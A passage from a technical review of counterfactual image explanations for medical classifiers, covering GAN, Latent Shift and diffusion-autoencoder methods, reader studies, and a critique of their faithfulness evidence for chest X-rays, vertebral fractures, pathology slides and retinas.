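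The methods ranked differently on realism, which is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance. It compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower distance means more realistic images. For X-rays altered to show cardiomegaly, the new method's distance was 4.3 times CycleGAN's, and xGEM's was 12.5 times CycleGAN's. CycleGAN made the most realistic pictures, but fewer than half of those for cardiomegaly changed the decision.

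Singla and colleagues trained the generator to produce a high flip rate. When they removed the divergence term, the flip rate for cardiomegaly fell from 91% to 43%, the same as CycleGAN's. The rate therefore measures how well the training carried over to new patients, though they take it as confirmation that the explanations are consistent with the classifier. It would be just as high if the generator drew a larger heart to pass the discriminator but flipped the classifier with a faint texture.

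Another of their experiments is more informative because it works on the original X-ray. They subtracted the picture for c = 0 from the picture for c = 1 and ranked the pixels by how much they differed. They then erased the highest-ranked pixels from the original and filled the gaps from the surroundings. The score fell faster than when they chose the pixels with gradient-based heat maps. This suggests that the places that change in the series matter to the classifier, although it leaves open what the classifier responds to there. Singla and colleagues add that X-rays with many erased pixels no longer look real, and that the classifier behaves inconsistently on them.

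### Measuring the heart and the lung base

Singla and colleagues measured two textbook signs to check whether the changes made medical sense. For cardiomegaly, they used the *cardiothoracic ratio*, which is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates cardiomegaly. For effusion, they used an object detector to score how healthy the costophrenic recess looked. This recess is a sharp angle that fluid fills in, so a sharp angle scored higher. The table gives the average for each group.

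| | Cardiothoracic ratio | Healthy-recess score |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays, classifier negative | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Negatives altered to positive | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Real X-rays, classifier positive | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Positives altered to negative | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Every change goes in the expected direction. The heart widens when the generator adds cardiomegaly and narrows when it is removed, and the recess becomes blunter with effusion and sharper without it. All the paired differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information.

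The sizes of the changes complicate that conclusion. Real positive and negative X-rays differ in cardiothoracic ratio by 0.10. Turning a positive into a negative lowered the ratio by 0.14, but turning a negative into a positive raised it by only 0.03 in the paired comparison. Singla and colleagues infer that a small increase in heart size is enough to change the decision, which would be true if nothing else relevant had changed in the picture.

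The spread makes this doubtful, because the widening of 0.03 had a standard deviation of 0.07. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the hearts did not widen at all, although their X-rays now scored above 0.8. Some of this may be measurement error, since the network that outlines the heart was trained on only 385 X-rays from other datasets. Otherwise, something besides heart width must have changed the score. The printed statistics also need some caution, because one confidence interval, from −0.18 to −0.09, does not contain its mean of −0.19.

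Even perfect measurements would describe only the generated pictures, not the classifier's reasons. At the imaginary hospital, the generator draws fluid because high-scoring X-rays contain it, so the recess score would fall there too, even though the classifier ignores fluid. A test like the pacemaker one would settle the matter by widening only the heart and checking whether the classifier's score changes.

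### Twelve residents judge the explanations

Singla and colleagues then asked 12 radiology residents to judge six X-rays for cardiomegaly. Two had high classifier scores, two intermediate and two low. For each X-ray, the residents gave their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's output without an explanation, and then saw three explanations in random order: a heat map, a loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video of the gradual series. After each, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly".

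Residents' average rating of their own understanding was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the gradual series. Only the difference between the gradual series and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018), so the experiment did not show that residents felt they understood more with the series than with a heat map. The analysis also treats the 72 ratings per condition as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

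The residents chose the gradual series as the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses. (The paper's table gives 0.24 for this, but 57% fits better with the shares for the other options, which add up to 39%.) They also agreed more strongly that its changes related to cardiomegaly, with an average of 3.46 against 2.83 for CycleGAN. But CycleGAN's images looked slightly more like real X-rays and more like the same patient. Some residents could see no change in CycleGAN's images.

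The residents' comments show why people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence. In 23 responses from the condition with no explanation, residents based their understanding on the classifier being right, or on the assumption that it reasoned as they did. One resident assumed that the AI was simply comparing the heart's width with the chest's. A video of a widening heart would strengthen that belief whether or not the classifier measures the heart. The researchers did not ask residents to predict the classifier's output on new X-rays, which they would have had to do to find out whether the belief was correct.

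In 17 responses to the gradual series, residents also noted changes unrelated to cardiomegaly, such as density and brightness. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. But residents noted the same problem in 17 responses to CycleGAN's images, and CycleGAN is trained without feedback from the classifier. This suggests that the data or the generators contribute to the changes. The classifier could still contribute too, because its scores determined which X-rays went into CycleGAN's two collections.

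### Latent Shift: moving along the classifier's gradient

Training a GAN for each finding is slow and often unstable. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method that works with an existing classifier. It needs an autoencoder, a network whose encoder E compresses an X-ray and whose decoder G redraws it. Cohen's group trained the autoencoder separately from the classifier, on four large public datasets.

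The encoder first turns the patient's X-ray into a code, z = E(x). The decoder redraws the X-ray from this code, and the classifier scores the result. The method then calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the code, shifts the code along that gradient and redraws the X-ray:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(G(z))/∂z

x_λ = G(z_λ)

If g is the gradient, the score after a small shift is approximately f(G(z)) + λ‖g‖², so a positive λ raises the score and a negative λ lowers it. Cohen and colleagues repeat the last two steps for a range of λ and join the resulting frames into a short looping video, hence the name "gifsplanation".

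The approximation fails for large shifts, which distorts the image. A search therefore sets the range of λ so that the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. The range extends further towards removing the disease because the disease was easiest to see when it disappeared. But a score of 0.9 that falls by 30% is still above 0.5, so a series may stop before the decision boundary and contain no counterfactual image in the strict sense.

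The formula also makes it possible to separate the classifier's contribution from the decoder's. By the chain rule, a small shift changes the image by about

λ · J Jᵀ ∇f

where ∇f is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels and J describes how each pixel responds to each number in the code. J depends only on the decoder. The viewer therefore sees what the classifier responds to after the decoder has filtered it.

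Suppose the decoder at the imaginary hospital has a single number that raises fluid and grain together, so J = (1, 1)ᵀ. Suppose also that the classifier's score is smooth, rises with grain at a rate a and doesn't depend on fluid, so ∇f = (0, a). The image then changes by λa(1, 1), with equal changes in fluid and grain. A decoder with separate numbers for fluid and grain would change the image by λ(0, a). This is the faithful answer because it changes only grain, which is all the classifier uses.

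Cohen and colleagues found that when the decoder used a large code, meaning many numbers to represent each image, the changes became spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. With a smaller code, the size of the heart changed smoothly, but with one that was too small, the ribs disappeared. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers by eye, although larger codes agreed better with the regions that experts had marked. Choosing a decoder by how medically sensible its pictures look could hide the classifier's reliance on something less sensible.

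The decoder also loses information before any shift is applied. Passing X-rays through the autoencoder lowered classifier scores by an average of 0.12 when the finding was present and 0.04 when it was absent. For one classifier, the average score for X-rays with effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The redrawn X-rays had lost something the classifier uses, so the video cannot show it.

Other results show that the classifier influences the picture. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, Latent Shift's maps lost their resemblance to the original maps faster than three gradient-based maps did. They also used the same autoencoder to explain two classifiers on the same X-ray. One picture changed mostly on one side of the heart and the other changed on both sides, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

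A later variation takes the direction from a medical concept instead of the classifier's gradient. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) report in a preliminary study, *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, that this works well for cardiomegaly but poorly for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), which tends to involve smaller changes. They attribute the poor result partly to details lost in reconstruction. The method did not beat their baseline.

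### Can radiologists spot a false positive?

Cohen and colleagues tested whether Latent Shift helps radiologists notice when the classifier is wrong. They used 240 X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive for one of six findings. Half of the labels were false positives. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient-based heat maps and once with a Latent Shift video and map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

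A useful explanation would raise confidence in true positives and lower it in false positives. Latent Shift raised confidence in true positives by 0.15 (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01). Confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 (standard deviation 1.06), but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

The increase for true positives is small, and it could simply mean that the videos make predictions more convincing, whether or not they are correct. The relevant measure for error detection is the difference between the two changes, which is 0.11 points. Two radiologists rated 120 X-rays of each kind, giving 240 pairs of ratings per group. If these pairs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the experiment cannot distinguish the difference from zero. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take roughly 1,300 pairs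 per group. Cohen and colleagues say that the results for false positives raise concerns about overconfidence, but add that some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, describes masses as the most promising finding. Confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. In some of the false positives, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the video showed the port shrinking. A video should expose this kind of error. For atelectasis, confidence rose by 0.23 for true positives and fell by 0.03 for false positives. These were the best results among six findings, each tested with 40 X-rays, so chance may have contributed to both.

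The videos also convinced one radiologist that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because the patient had a chest tube. The heat maps were consistent with this shortcut. The classifier was reasonably good at recognising pneumothorax, but the regions that all the methods highlighted barely overlapped with the areas that experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues add that the classifier's input, at 224 by 224 pixels, is probably too coarse to show the thin edge of a collapsed lung. But nobody removed the tube from the X-rays and ran the classifier again, as Singla's group did with pacemakers.

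### Non-experts predict the classifier

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) measured how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its output. The classifier separates normal chest X-rays from those with lung opacity, a clouding the researchers treat as a sign of pneumonia. It was right on 91.7% of test images, and they chose not to improve it further so that participants would also see its mistakes.

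Their generator is a CycleGAN with one more loss, which grows when the classifier does not assign the translated image to the opposite class. If G turns normal lungs into lungs with pneumonia, the loss for a normal X-ray x is

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

where C outputs the probabilities of "normal" and "pneumonia". A matching term covers the reverse direction. This raised the share of images that flipped the classifier from 37.75% to 94.68%. As with Singla's method, the generator had learned to do exactly what the measure counts. The poor result without the extra loss is more revealing, because it shows that translating between images labelled healthy and diseased often fails to produce what this classifier requires.

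In the experiment, 118 people each predicted the classifier's output for 12 X-rays, six that it had classified correctly and six that it had not. Only 8 of the participants had experience in health care. Each participant saw one type of explanation: a counterfactual image, a heat map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or a map from LIME. LRP traces the output back to individual pixels, while LIME marks the most important patches. Participants used a slider to fade from the original X-ray to the explanation.

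Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted the classifier's decisions much better than those who saw LRP or LIME explanations, by 1.47 and 1.55 standard deviations respectively. They were also more confident, but only in predictions that were correct.

However, participants could see the explanation while they predicted the classifier's decision, and a counterfactual image reveals that decision because it always changes the X-ray towards the opposite class. If moving the slider clouds the lungs, the classifier must have labelled the X-ray "normal", and if the lungs clear, it must have labelled it "pneumonia". A participant who worked out this rule could score highly without knowing what the classifier uses. The heat maps gave no such clue, particularly since Mertes and colleagues had left out the regions that counted against the classifier's decision. The study also had no group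 without an explanation. Testing participants on new X-rays without explanations would show whether they had learned anything that carries over.

The participants' written answers avoid part of this problem. After the 12 predictions, Mertes and colleagues asked what the AI pays attention to, and gave credit for answers that mentioned opacity or clear lungs. Participants with counterfactual images scored higher here too, by 0.85 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.66 compared with LIME. Many of the others named organs or regions instead. But the researchers marked answers on the assumption that the classifier uses opacity, because that is what the labels mean. If it had learned a shortcut instead, a participant who identified the shortcut would have lost marks.

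Participants trusted the classifier more with counterfactual images than with LRP, but not significantly more than with LIME, even though participants given LIME were much worse at predicting its decisions. Mertes and colleagues also warn that their images exaggerate the change. They trained the generator to produce images that the classifier labels with high confidence, so that non-experts could see the difference, but experts might prefer an image nearer the decision boundary. They expect the method to work best on signs that are textures, such as clouding, and have not tested it on signs that depend on an object's position.

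### Later reader studies

A test of error detection should measure how often clinicians reject wrong outputs and how often they mistakenly reject right ones. Most of these experiments, and several later studies of altered images, measured something else. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 medical students and doctors a real X-ray and two altered versions of it. Participants had to pick the version that showed a named condition, using a slider that gave partial credit, and averaged 67.0%. Their confidence was fairly high but had no significant relationship with their accuracy. The images came from a generator meant for teaching, so there was no classifier whose mistakes participants could catch.

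*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, a study of retinal images, used a reader test to measure realism. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their counterfactual images useful for auditing a classifier.

The clinical study *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested another kind of explanation, which shows the areas of the face that the AI used. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI support. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.056 if they saw only its prediction and by 0.154 if they also saw the explanation. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.296 with the prediction alone and by 0.409 with the explanation. Explanations therefore moved confidence in the right direction in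 both cases, which Latent Shift did not achieve for false positives. But the standard errors were large, and the researchers say they would need more participants to confirm the effect.

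## Disease severity as a direction in a diffusion autoencoder

The chest X-ray systems vary a classifier's confidence, but clinicians often want to know how severe a disease is. Radiologists grade a compression fracture of the spine, for example, by how much height the vertebra has lost. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) redraw a patient's scan at a chosen grade. They treat severity as a direction in latent space, and moving the scan's code forward or backward along it makes the disease look worse or milder.

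Their classifier also differs from the earlier ones in that it takes the output of the generator's encoder as input instead of the image, so the two models share one latent space.

### Two codes for one scan

A *diffusion model* is a generator that learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

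The factor α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image x_t. After training, it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at a time.

A *diffusion autoencoder*, which Konpat Preechakul and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an encoder. The encoder compresses the original image into a code w, which has 512 numbers in Atad and colleagues' version, and the denoising network θ receives this code as a hint. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

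‖θ(x_t, t, w) − ε‖²

A hint that summarises the image well makes the noise easier to predict, so the encoder learns to put the image's main features into w. This step needs no diagnoses, so unlabelled scans are enough.

Because the 512 numbers in w cannot encode every detail, the method also computes a noise code, x_T, by running the denoising steps backwards from the patient's scan. With both codes, the network can reproduce the scan closely. To make a counterfactual image, Atad and colleagues change w and keep x_T, which helps preserve the patient's fine detail. The classifier receives only w, so it cannot use information found only in x_T.

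A generator has to reproduce a fracture before it can show one changing. Atad and colleagues compared the diffusion autoencoder with a GAN, StyleGAN2, which mostly lost the fracture cavity when it reconstructed a vertebra. The diffusion autoencoder kept the shape better, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.040, compared with 0.098 for StyleGAN2.

### From distance to grade

Atad and colleagues next encode the labelled scans and fit a linear classifier to the codes. Its decision boundary is the set of codes for which

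n · w + b = 0

where n contains one weight for each number in the code. Geometrically, n is the *normal*, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and it points towards the disease. The signed distance of a code from the boundary is

dist(w) = (n · w + b) / ‖n‖

where ‖n‖ is the length of n. Diseased codes should have positive distances and healthy ones negative distances. For a counterfactual image, the method reflects the code across the boundary, as if in a mirror, and redraws the scan:

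w′ = w − 2 · dist(w) · n / ‖n‖

The last factor, n / ‖n‖, is the unit normal, or n scaled to length 1. The paper's printed formula omits this factor, so it subtracts a single number from a list of numbers.

For example, if a code has only two numbers, w = (3, 4), with n = (3, 4) and b = −5, then n · w = 25 and ‖n‖ = 5, so the distance is (25 − 5)/5 = 4. The unit normal is (0.6, 0.8), and the reflected code is (3, 4) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). Its distance is (−15 − 5)/5 = −4, so it is as far from the boundary on the healthy side as the original was on the diseased side. A search for the smallest change would stop just past the boundary, near (0.6, 0.8), and the resulting image would show a borderline case.

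Vertebral fractures have four grades on the Genant scale, from G0 (no fracture) to G3 (more than 40% of the height lost). Atad and colleagues convert distance into grade with a straight line fitted to the average distances of G0 and G3 vertebrae. If those averages were −2 and 4, consecutive grades would be two units apart, and the code in the example would be a G3. Redrawing it as a G2 would mean moving it to distance 2, at (1.8, 2.4), and redrawing it as a G1 would mean moving it to the boundary, at (0.6, 0.8).

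This calibration doesn't need intermediate grades, which is useful because they are scarce and radiologists disagree about them. But without them, it doesn't check whether a vertebra drawn as G1 or G2 looks like a real one.

### Detecting fractures and grading them

The vertebra data consist of 12,019 CT slices, each 96 by 96 pixels and centred on one vertebra. Of the 1,248 slices with a fracture, only 220 have a grade, and 44 of those are G3. The table compares classifiers that use the diffusion autoencoder's codes with DenseNet121, a conventional network trained on images and labels together. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random fractured vertebra above a random healthy one. The F1 score for grading is an average over the grades. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses the boundary with the widest margin.

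| Classifier | Detection (AUC) | Grading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on the codes, grade from distance | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| SVM on the codes, grade from distance | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| SVM on the codes, trained on the grades | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The codes detect fractures almost as well as DenseNet121. Grading is clearly worse, and the better detector of the two is the worse grader. A boundary can separate fractured from healthy vertebrae well even when distance from it doesn't measure severity well.

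Atad and colleagues also tested whether distance and grade are linearly related. When they calibrated on G0, G2 and G3, a straight line gave an F1 score of 0.42 and a cubic curve gave 0.56. These scores are uncertain because there were so few graded fractures, but they suggest that equal steps in the code do not correspond to equal steps in severity.

On other diseases the method roughly matched DenseNet121, though sometimes both did badly. For degeneration of the discs between vertebrae, its AUC was 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.64 for DenseNet121. The best F1 score over the five grades was 0.33, while guessing would score about 0.2.

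### A lung, a neighbouring vertebra and a disc

Flaws in the altered images give clues about the classifier. When Atad and colleagues pushed vertebrae further and further towards "healthy", a lung appeared in the image. They attribute this to the code moving the vertebra up the spine to chest level, where fractures are less common. The codes do cluster by position in the spine, so the classifier could have learned position as a shortcut.

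If that is right, the lung faithfully reflects a flaw in the classifier. But the lung appeared only far along the healthy direction, where the generator may have had few real examples to learn from, so it could instead be an artefact of moving the image too far. Comparing the classifier's distances for healthy vertebrae from different levels of the spine would help to distinguish these explanations, since a classifier that uses position should rate the upper ones healthier.

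In another series, the central vertebra, the one being graded, stayed the same while the one above it collapsed. Each slice shows several vertebrae, and the code had apparently mixed them up. Atad and colleagues count this as both a failure of the method and a success for the explanation, because it reveals that the model bases the grade on the wrong bone. A heat map might also have revealed this error.

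A clinician reviewing examples found a disc that the system had drawn as grade V, the most degenerated grade. A real grade V disc has collapsed, but this one had lost only a little signal and hardly any height, and the clinician thought it should be grade II. Since the classifier could barely detect disc degeneration, the picture may have accurately shown what the classifier had learned. The clinician also found that retinas became blurrier as the system edited them to look healthier, and that removing the swelling around a brain tumour changed the size of the brain in the picture. The size change suggests that the model associates swelling with the height at which the slice cuts through the head.

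### What sharing the codes does and doesn't solve

In Singla's and Cohen's systems, the generator might not have been able to represent what the classifier used. Here, the classifier can use only what is in w, and the generator redraws the image from w. The direction n is also exact and the same for every patient, so there is no search that could end at a point where the classifier behaves oddly.

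The picture can still mislead by changing a feature the classifier ignores. In the imaginary hospital, fluid u and scanner grain v rise together, and the classifier uses only grain. Suppose the encoder stores each X-ray as w = (u − v, v). This code is sensible because real patients lie near u = v, so the first number hardly varies. The classifier needs only the second number, so n = (0, 1), and the boundary is at v = 0.5. A patient with u = v = 0.1 has the code (0, 0.1). Reflecting this code across the boundary gives (0, 0.9), which the decoder turns into an X-ray with u = 0.9 and v = 0.9.

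The fluid has risen from 0.1 to 0.9 even though the classifier does not use it. The image the decoder produces after a move along the normal depends on how the encoder happened to arrange its numbers.

Redrawing can also undo the flip, because the redrawn image may not encode back to the same place, even though the reflected code is guaranteed to be on the other side of the boundary. Atad and colleagues do not report how often their altered images change the classifier's output when re-encoded.

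The larger limitation is that the explanation applies only to a classifier built on these codes, so the method can't explain a fracture detector that a hospital already has. The hospital could replace its detector with one that the method can explain, but it might have to accept an AUC of 0.96 instead of 0.98. Work on tissue slides has found greater losses in performance on some tasks.

### Tissue slides and the pathologists' checklist

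Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin, stained slices of tissue. A digitised slide is far too large for a generator to redraw at once, so Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues cut slides into tiles and trained diffusion autoencoders on them. They describe the system, MoPaDi, in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026).

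Many labels apply to a patient and not to any particular tile. For these, MoPaDi uses *multiple instance learning*, in which the classifier receives the codes of many tiles and learns how much weight to give each. Such a classifier is not linear, so it has no single normal. MoPaDi instead follows the gradient of the target diagnosis's score s with respect to the code of one tile:

w′ = w + α · 512 · ∇s(w)

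The setting α controls how far the code moves, and 512 is the number of values in the code. MoPaDi edits the five tiles that contributed most to the classifier's output. The table gives the classifiers' AUCs in cross-validation, then on slides from another source.

| Task | Cross-validation | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer: microsatellite instability or not | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Liver: hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma | 0.96 | 0.85 |
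| Lung: adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Breast: ductal or lobular carcinoma | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Microsatellite instability is a build-up of errors in repetitive DNA, which laboratories normally test for. It can also be predicted from a stained slide because these tumours tend to look different. Žigutytė and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is only moderately good at this and that classifiers built on pathology foundation models (large encoders trained on huge numbers of slides) do better. They therefore use MoPaDi's pictures to audit the classifier and to suggest hypotheses about the disease. Because the classifier has to share the autoencoder's codes, it is not the one a laboratory would choose.

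Three pathologists used a checklist of features to assess the first and last images in 52 series of tiles for microsatellite instability and 32 for lung cancer. As tiles moved towards instability, glands disappeared, solid growth became more prominent and mucin increased, which fits what is known about these tumours. In the lung series, glands replaced keratin and other squamous features, though some tiles kept squamous features that would be unusual in an adenocarcinoma.

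This is decent evidence that the pictures make medical sense, but weaker evidence about the classifier, because a checklist of expected features is better for confirming those features than for finding an unexpected shortcut. The reported percentages are also on the high side, because they count a feature as present if even one pathologist ticked it.

Four raters judged whether each of 300 tiles was real or synthetic. Half were synthetic, and the raters took 41.7% of those for real. A few edits had anatomical errors, such as incomplete basement membranes, the thin layers beneath the epithelium. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also warns that edits can violate biological constraints unless the generator has rules to prevent it.

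### Separating stain from tissue

Many of the MoPaDi images changed colour as well as structure. Hospitals stain slides differently, so a classifier can use colour as a shortcut for where a slide came from. Žigutytė and colleagues tested for this by making two hybrids of each original tile x and its altered version x′. One hybrid, x_stain, has the original tissue in the new colours, and the other, x_tissue, has the new tissue in the original colours. The classifier scores all four images, and the contribution of the stain is

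½ [s(x_stain) − s(x)] + ½ [s(x′) − s(x_tissue)]

This averages the effect of changing the stain before the tissue and after it. Suppose the original tile scores −4, the altered tile 4, x_stain −3 and x_tissue 2. Changing the stain first raises the score by 1 (from −4 to −3), and changing it second raises the score by 2 (from 2 to 4). The stain therefore contributes the average, 1.5, and the tissue contributes the other 6.5 of the total change of 8.

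Across 108 patients, edits towards microsatellite instability raised the classifier's score by a median of 8.9. Tissue changes contributed a median of 7.4 and stain changes a median of 1.1. This is the most direct evidence on faithfulness that Žigutytė and colleagues report, because it varies one factor at a time and reruns the same classifier. They caution that their stain transfer method does not perfectly separate stain from tissue. "Tissue" also covers every change other than stain, so the result does not show whether the classifier responds to the glands, the mucin or something the pathologists did not notice.

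They also ran the altered tiles through three other classifiers, each built on a different foundation model, and all three classifiers' predictions shifted towards the intended diagnosis. This makes it unlikely that the changes were adversarial, since an adversarial change that works on one classifier often fails on others. But all three were trained on the same slides as the original classifier, so they could have learned the same shortcuts.

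### Explaining a model trained elsewhere

More recent work tries to keep the diffusion autoencoder without giving up the existing model. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, explain a *regressor*, a model that outputs a number instead of a class. Their regressor r estimates age from photographs of faces, and they trained it separately from the autoencoder. They pick a target age y and search for a new code:

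minimise over w′:  (r(G(w′, x_T)) − y)² + λ · ‖w′ − w‖₁

G is the diffusion decoder, and the last term adds up how much each number in the code has changed. Because r takes the redrawn image as input, this works for any regressor that can supply gradients, but each picture needs a new search.

The method often added glasses to young people's faces to raise the regressor's estimate of their age. Ha and Bender checked this by adding glasses to other photographs with a separate image editor. The estimated age rose by seven years on average, and by eleven in one case. The finding is convincing because the check did not rely on the generator that produced the original pictures. Nobody ran a similar check on the neighbouring vertebra in Atad's work, though an image editor could have collapsed that bone alone.

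Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use a foundation model as the encoder and train only the decoder. If a classifier was built on the foundation model's codes, they can reflect an image's code across that classifier's own boundary. For any other classifier, they first fit a linear approximation to its outputs, so the pictures explain the approximation.

They also reflect along one component of the code at a time, to separate changes that would otherwise appear together. With v the direction of the component, the move is

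w′ = w − 2 · [(n · w) / (n · v)] · v

for a boundary with b = 0. Changing one thing makes the picture easier to interpret, but the code has to travel further. In the earlier example, where b is −5 and n · w + b replaces n · w, flipping the score through the first number alone takes a move of 13.3 instead of 8. Bender and Morik note that such moves sometimes leave the region where the decoder works well.

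They measured how often the pictures flipped both the classifier and a second one trained from scratch to imitate it, a test that should exclude most adversarial changes. On celebrity portraits, the rate was 42% for a separately trained classifier and 49% for a linear one on the foundation model's own codes. Every code had crossed the linear classifier's boundary before the image was redrawn, so about half the flips were lost in redrawing or did not carry over to the second classifier. A slower search method reached 92% for the separately trained classifier. These results are for faces, not scans, but they are a reason to measure the flip after the image is redrawn.

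*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) explains a whole-slide classifier that uses tile codes from a pathology foundation model. It shifts those codes towards patterns typical of the target diagnosis, redraws the tiles with a diffusion model, encodes them again and reruns the classifier. In a blinded review, six pathologists judged SCALE's tissue more plausible in 91.7% of comparisons with other methods. Working with foundation-model codes removes much of MoPaDi's limitation, because the better pathology classifiers already use foundation models. Explaining a classifier that works directly from pixels would still require a search or an approximation.

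### A smooth series and the course of a disease

A series of images from G0 to G3 looks like a film of a vertebra collapsing. Atad and colleagues hope that such images could help clinicians anticipate how a disease will progress, but they leave testing this to future studies. The idea has some support, because the classifier puts mild and severe cases roughly in order and the decoder fills in realistic images between them.

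But the decoder would produce a smooth series between almost any two groups of images. MoPaDi gradually turns squamous cell carcinoma of the lung into adenocarcinoma, which is a different type of cancer, not a later stage of the same one. The intermediate tiles are decoded from codes that lie between those of the two groups. Žigutytė and colleagues state that their edits do not imply biological causality.

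The series can also show differences between groups of patients that are not part of the disease. The lung in Atad's pictures is an example, because the lung lies beside vertebrae higher in the spine, and a vertebra does not move up the spine as it heals.

Another weakness of a straight path is that diseases may change different features at different stages. Ha and Bender found this pattern with age. Between 20 and 40, the main change was an added earring, along with changes to the smile and nose, while wrinkles, thinner hair and a wider neck became more important later. Their method can follow these shifts because it searches separately for each target. Atad's method moves every code in the same direction at every grade, although the decoder can still turn equal steps in the code into unequal changes in the image.

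The classifier's score also doesn't measure how far along the series a patient is. When Qin and colleagues raised the strength of the edit from 0 to 40% in one tissue region, the probability of the target diagnosis rose from 0.021 to 0.999. Raising the strength further, to 100%, nearly tripled the presence of the target pattern but barely changed the classifier's output. In prostate cancer, editing about 1% of the tiles was enough to raise the probability of Gleason pattern 5, the most aggressive growth pattern, above 0.9.

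Work on brain imaging comes closer to modelling a disease over time. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) makes the approach practical for three-dimensional MRI by running the diffusion in a compressed space, with Alzheimer's disease as its test case. *AD-DAE* (2025) shifts the codes of brain scans according to age and disease status, and reports that moving the codes in a straight line can approximate complicated changes in brain shape. It does not need pairs of scans from the same person, which makes data easier to find. However, 80-year-olds with Alzheimer's differ from 65-year-olds without it in more ways than age and the disease.

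Keeping the person recognisable does not solve this, because a picture can preserve identity without being faithful to the underlying causal model. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as separate challenges. The same patient's later scans would provide a direct test. Researchers could encode the first scan, move its code to the grade the patient later reached, and compare the redrawn image with the real follow-up. If the redrawn image were no closer to the follow-up than to other patients' scans of the same grade, the series would have captured the grade but not the patient's own course.

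## Retinal counterfactuals and the test of realism

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye, where it appears as tiny red dots (microaneurysms), larger bleeds and yellowish deposits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues redraw a patient's photograph with these signs added or removed. Ophthalmologists could hardly tell the redrawn photographs from real ones.

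The paper mainly addresses the patient question of how this eye would have looked with the disease. Its suggested uses include training doctors and showing patients what poor blood sugar control could do. An earlier preprint of the work, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), addressed the model question by presenting the pictures as explanations of classifiers' decisions.

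### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion autoencoder edits a scan by changing the scan's code. Ilanchezian and colleagues instead change the image while a diffusion model is removing noise from it, a technique called *classifier guidance*. They follow *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), which developed a version of the technique for everyday photographs.

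The method first adds noise to the patient's photograph, but stops halfway through the usual schedule. This hides fine detail and keeps the rough layout of the eye. The diffusion model then predicts the noise ε̂ in the noisy image x_t, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

For example, if α_t is 0.64, a pixel value of 0.9 with predicted noise of 0.5 becomes (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.75. The classifier scores the estimated clean image, x̂₀, because it was not trained on noisy images. The method then calculates g, the gradient of log p(disease | x̂₀) with respect to x_t. This is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises the log-probability of the disease fastest.

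Without guidance, the diffusion model would draw the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve with mean m and variance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean to

m′ = m + Σ · ‖m‖ · (c · g/‖g‖ − λ · h/‖h‖)

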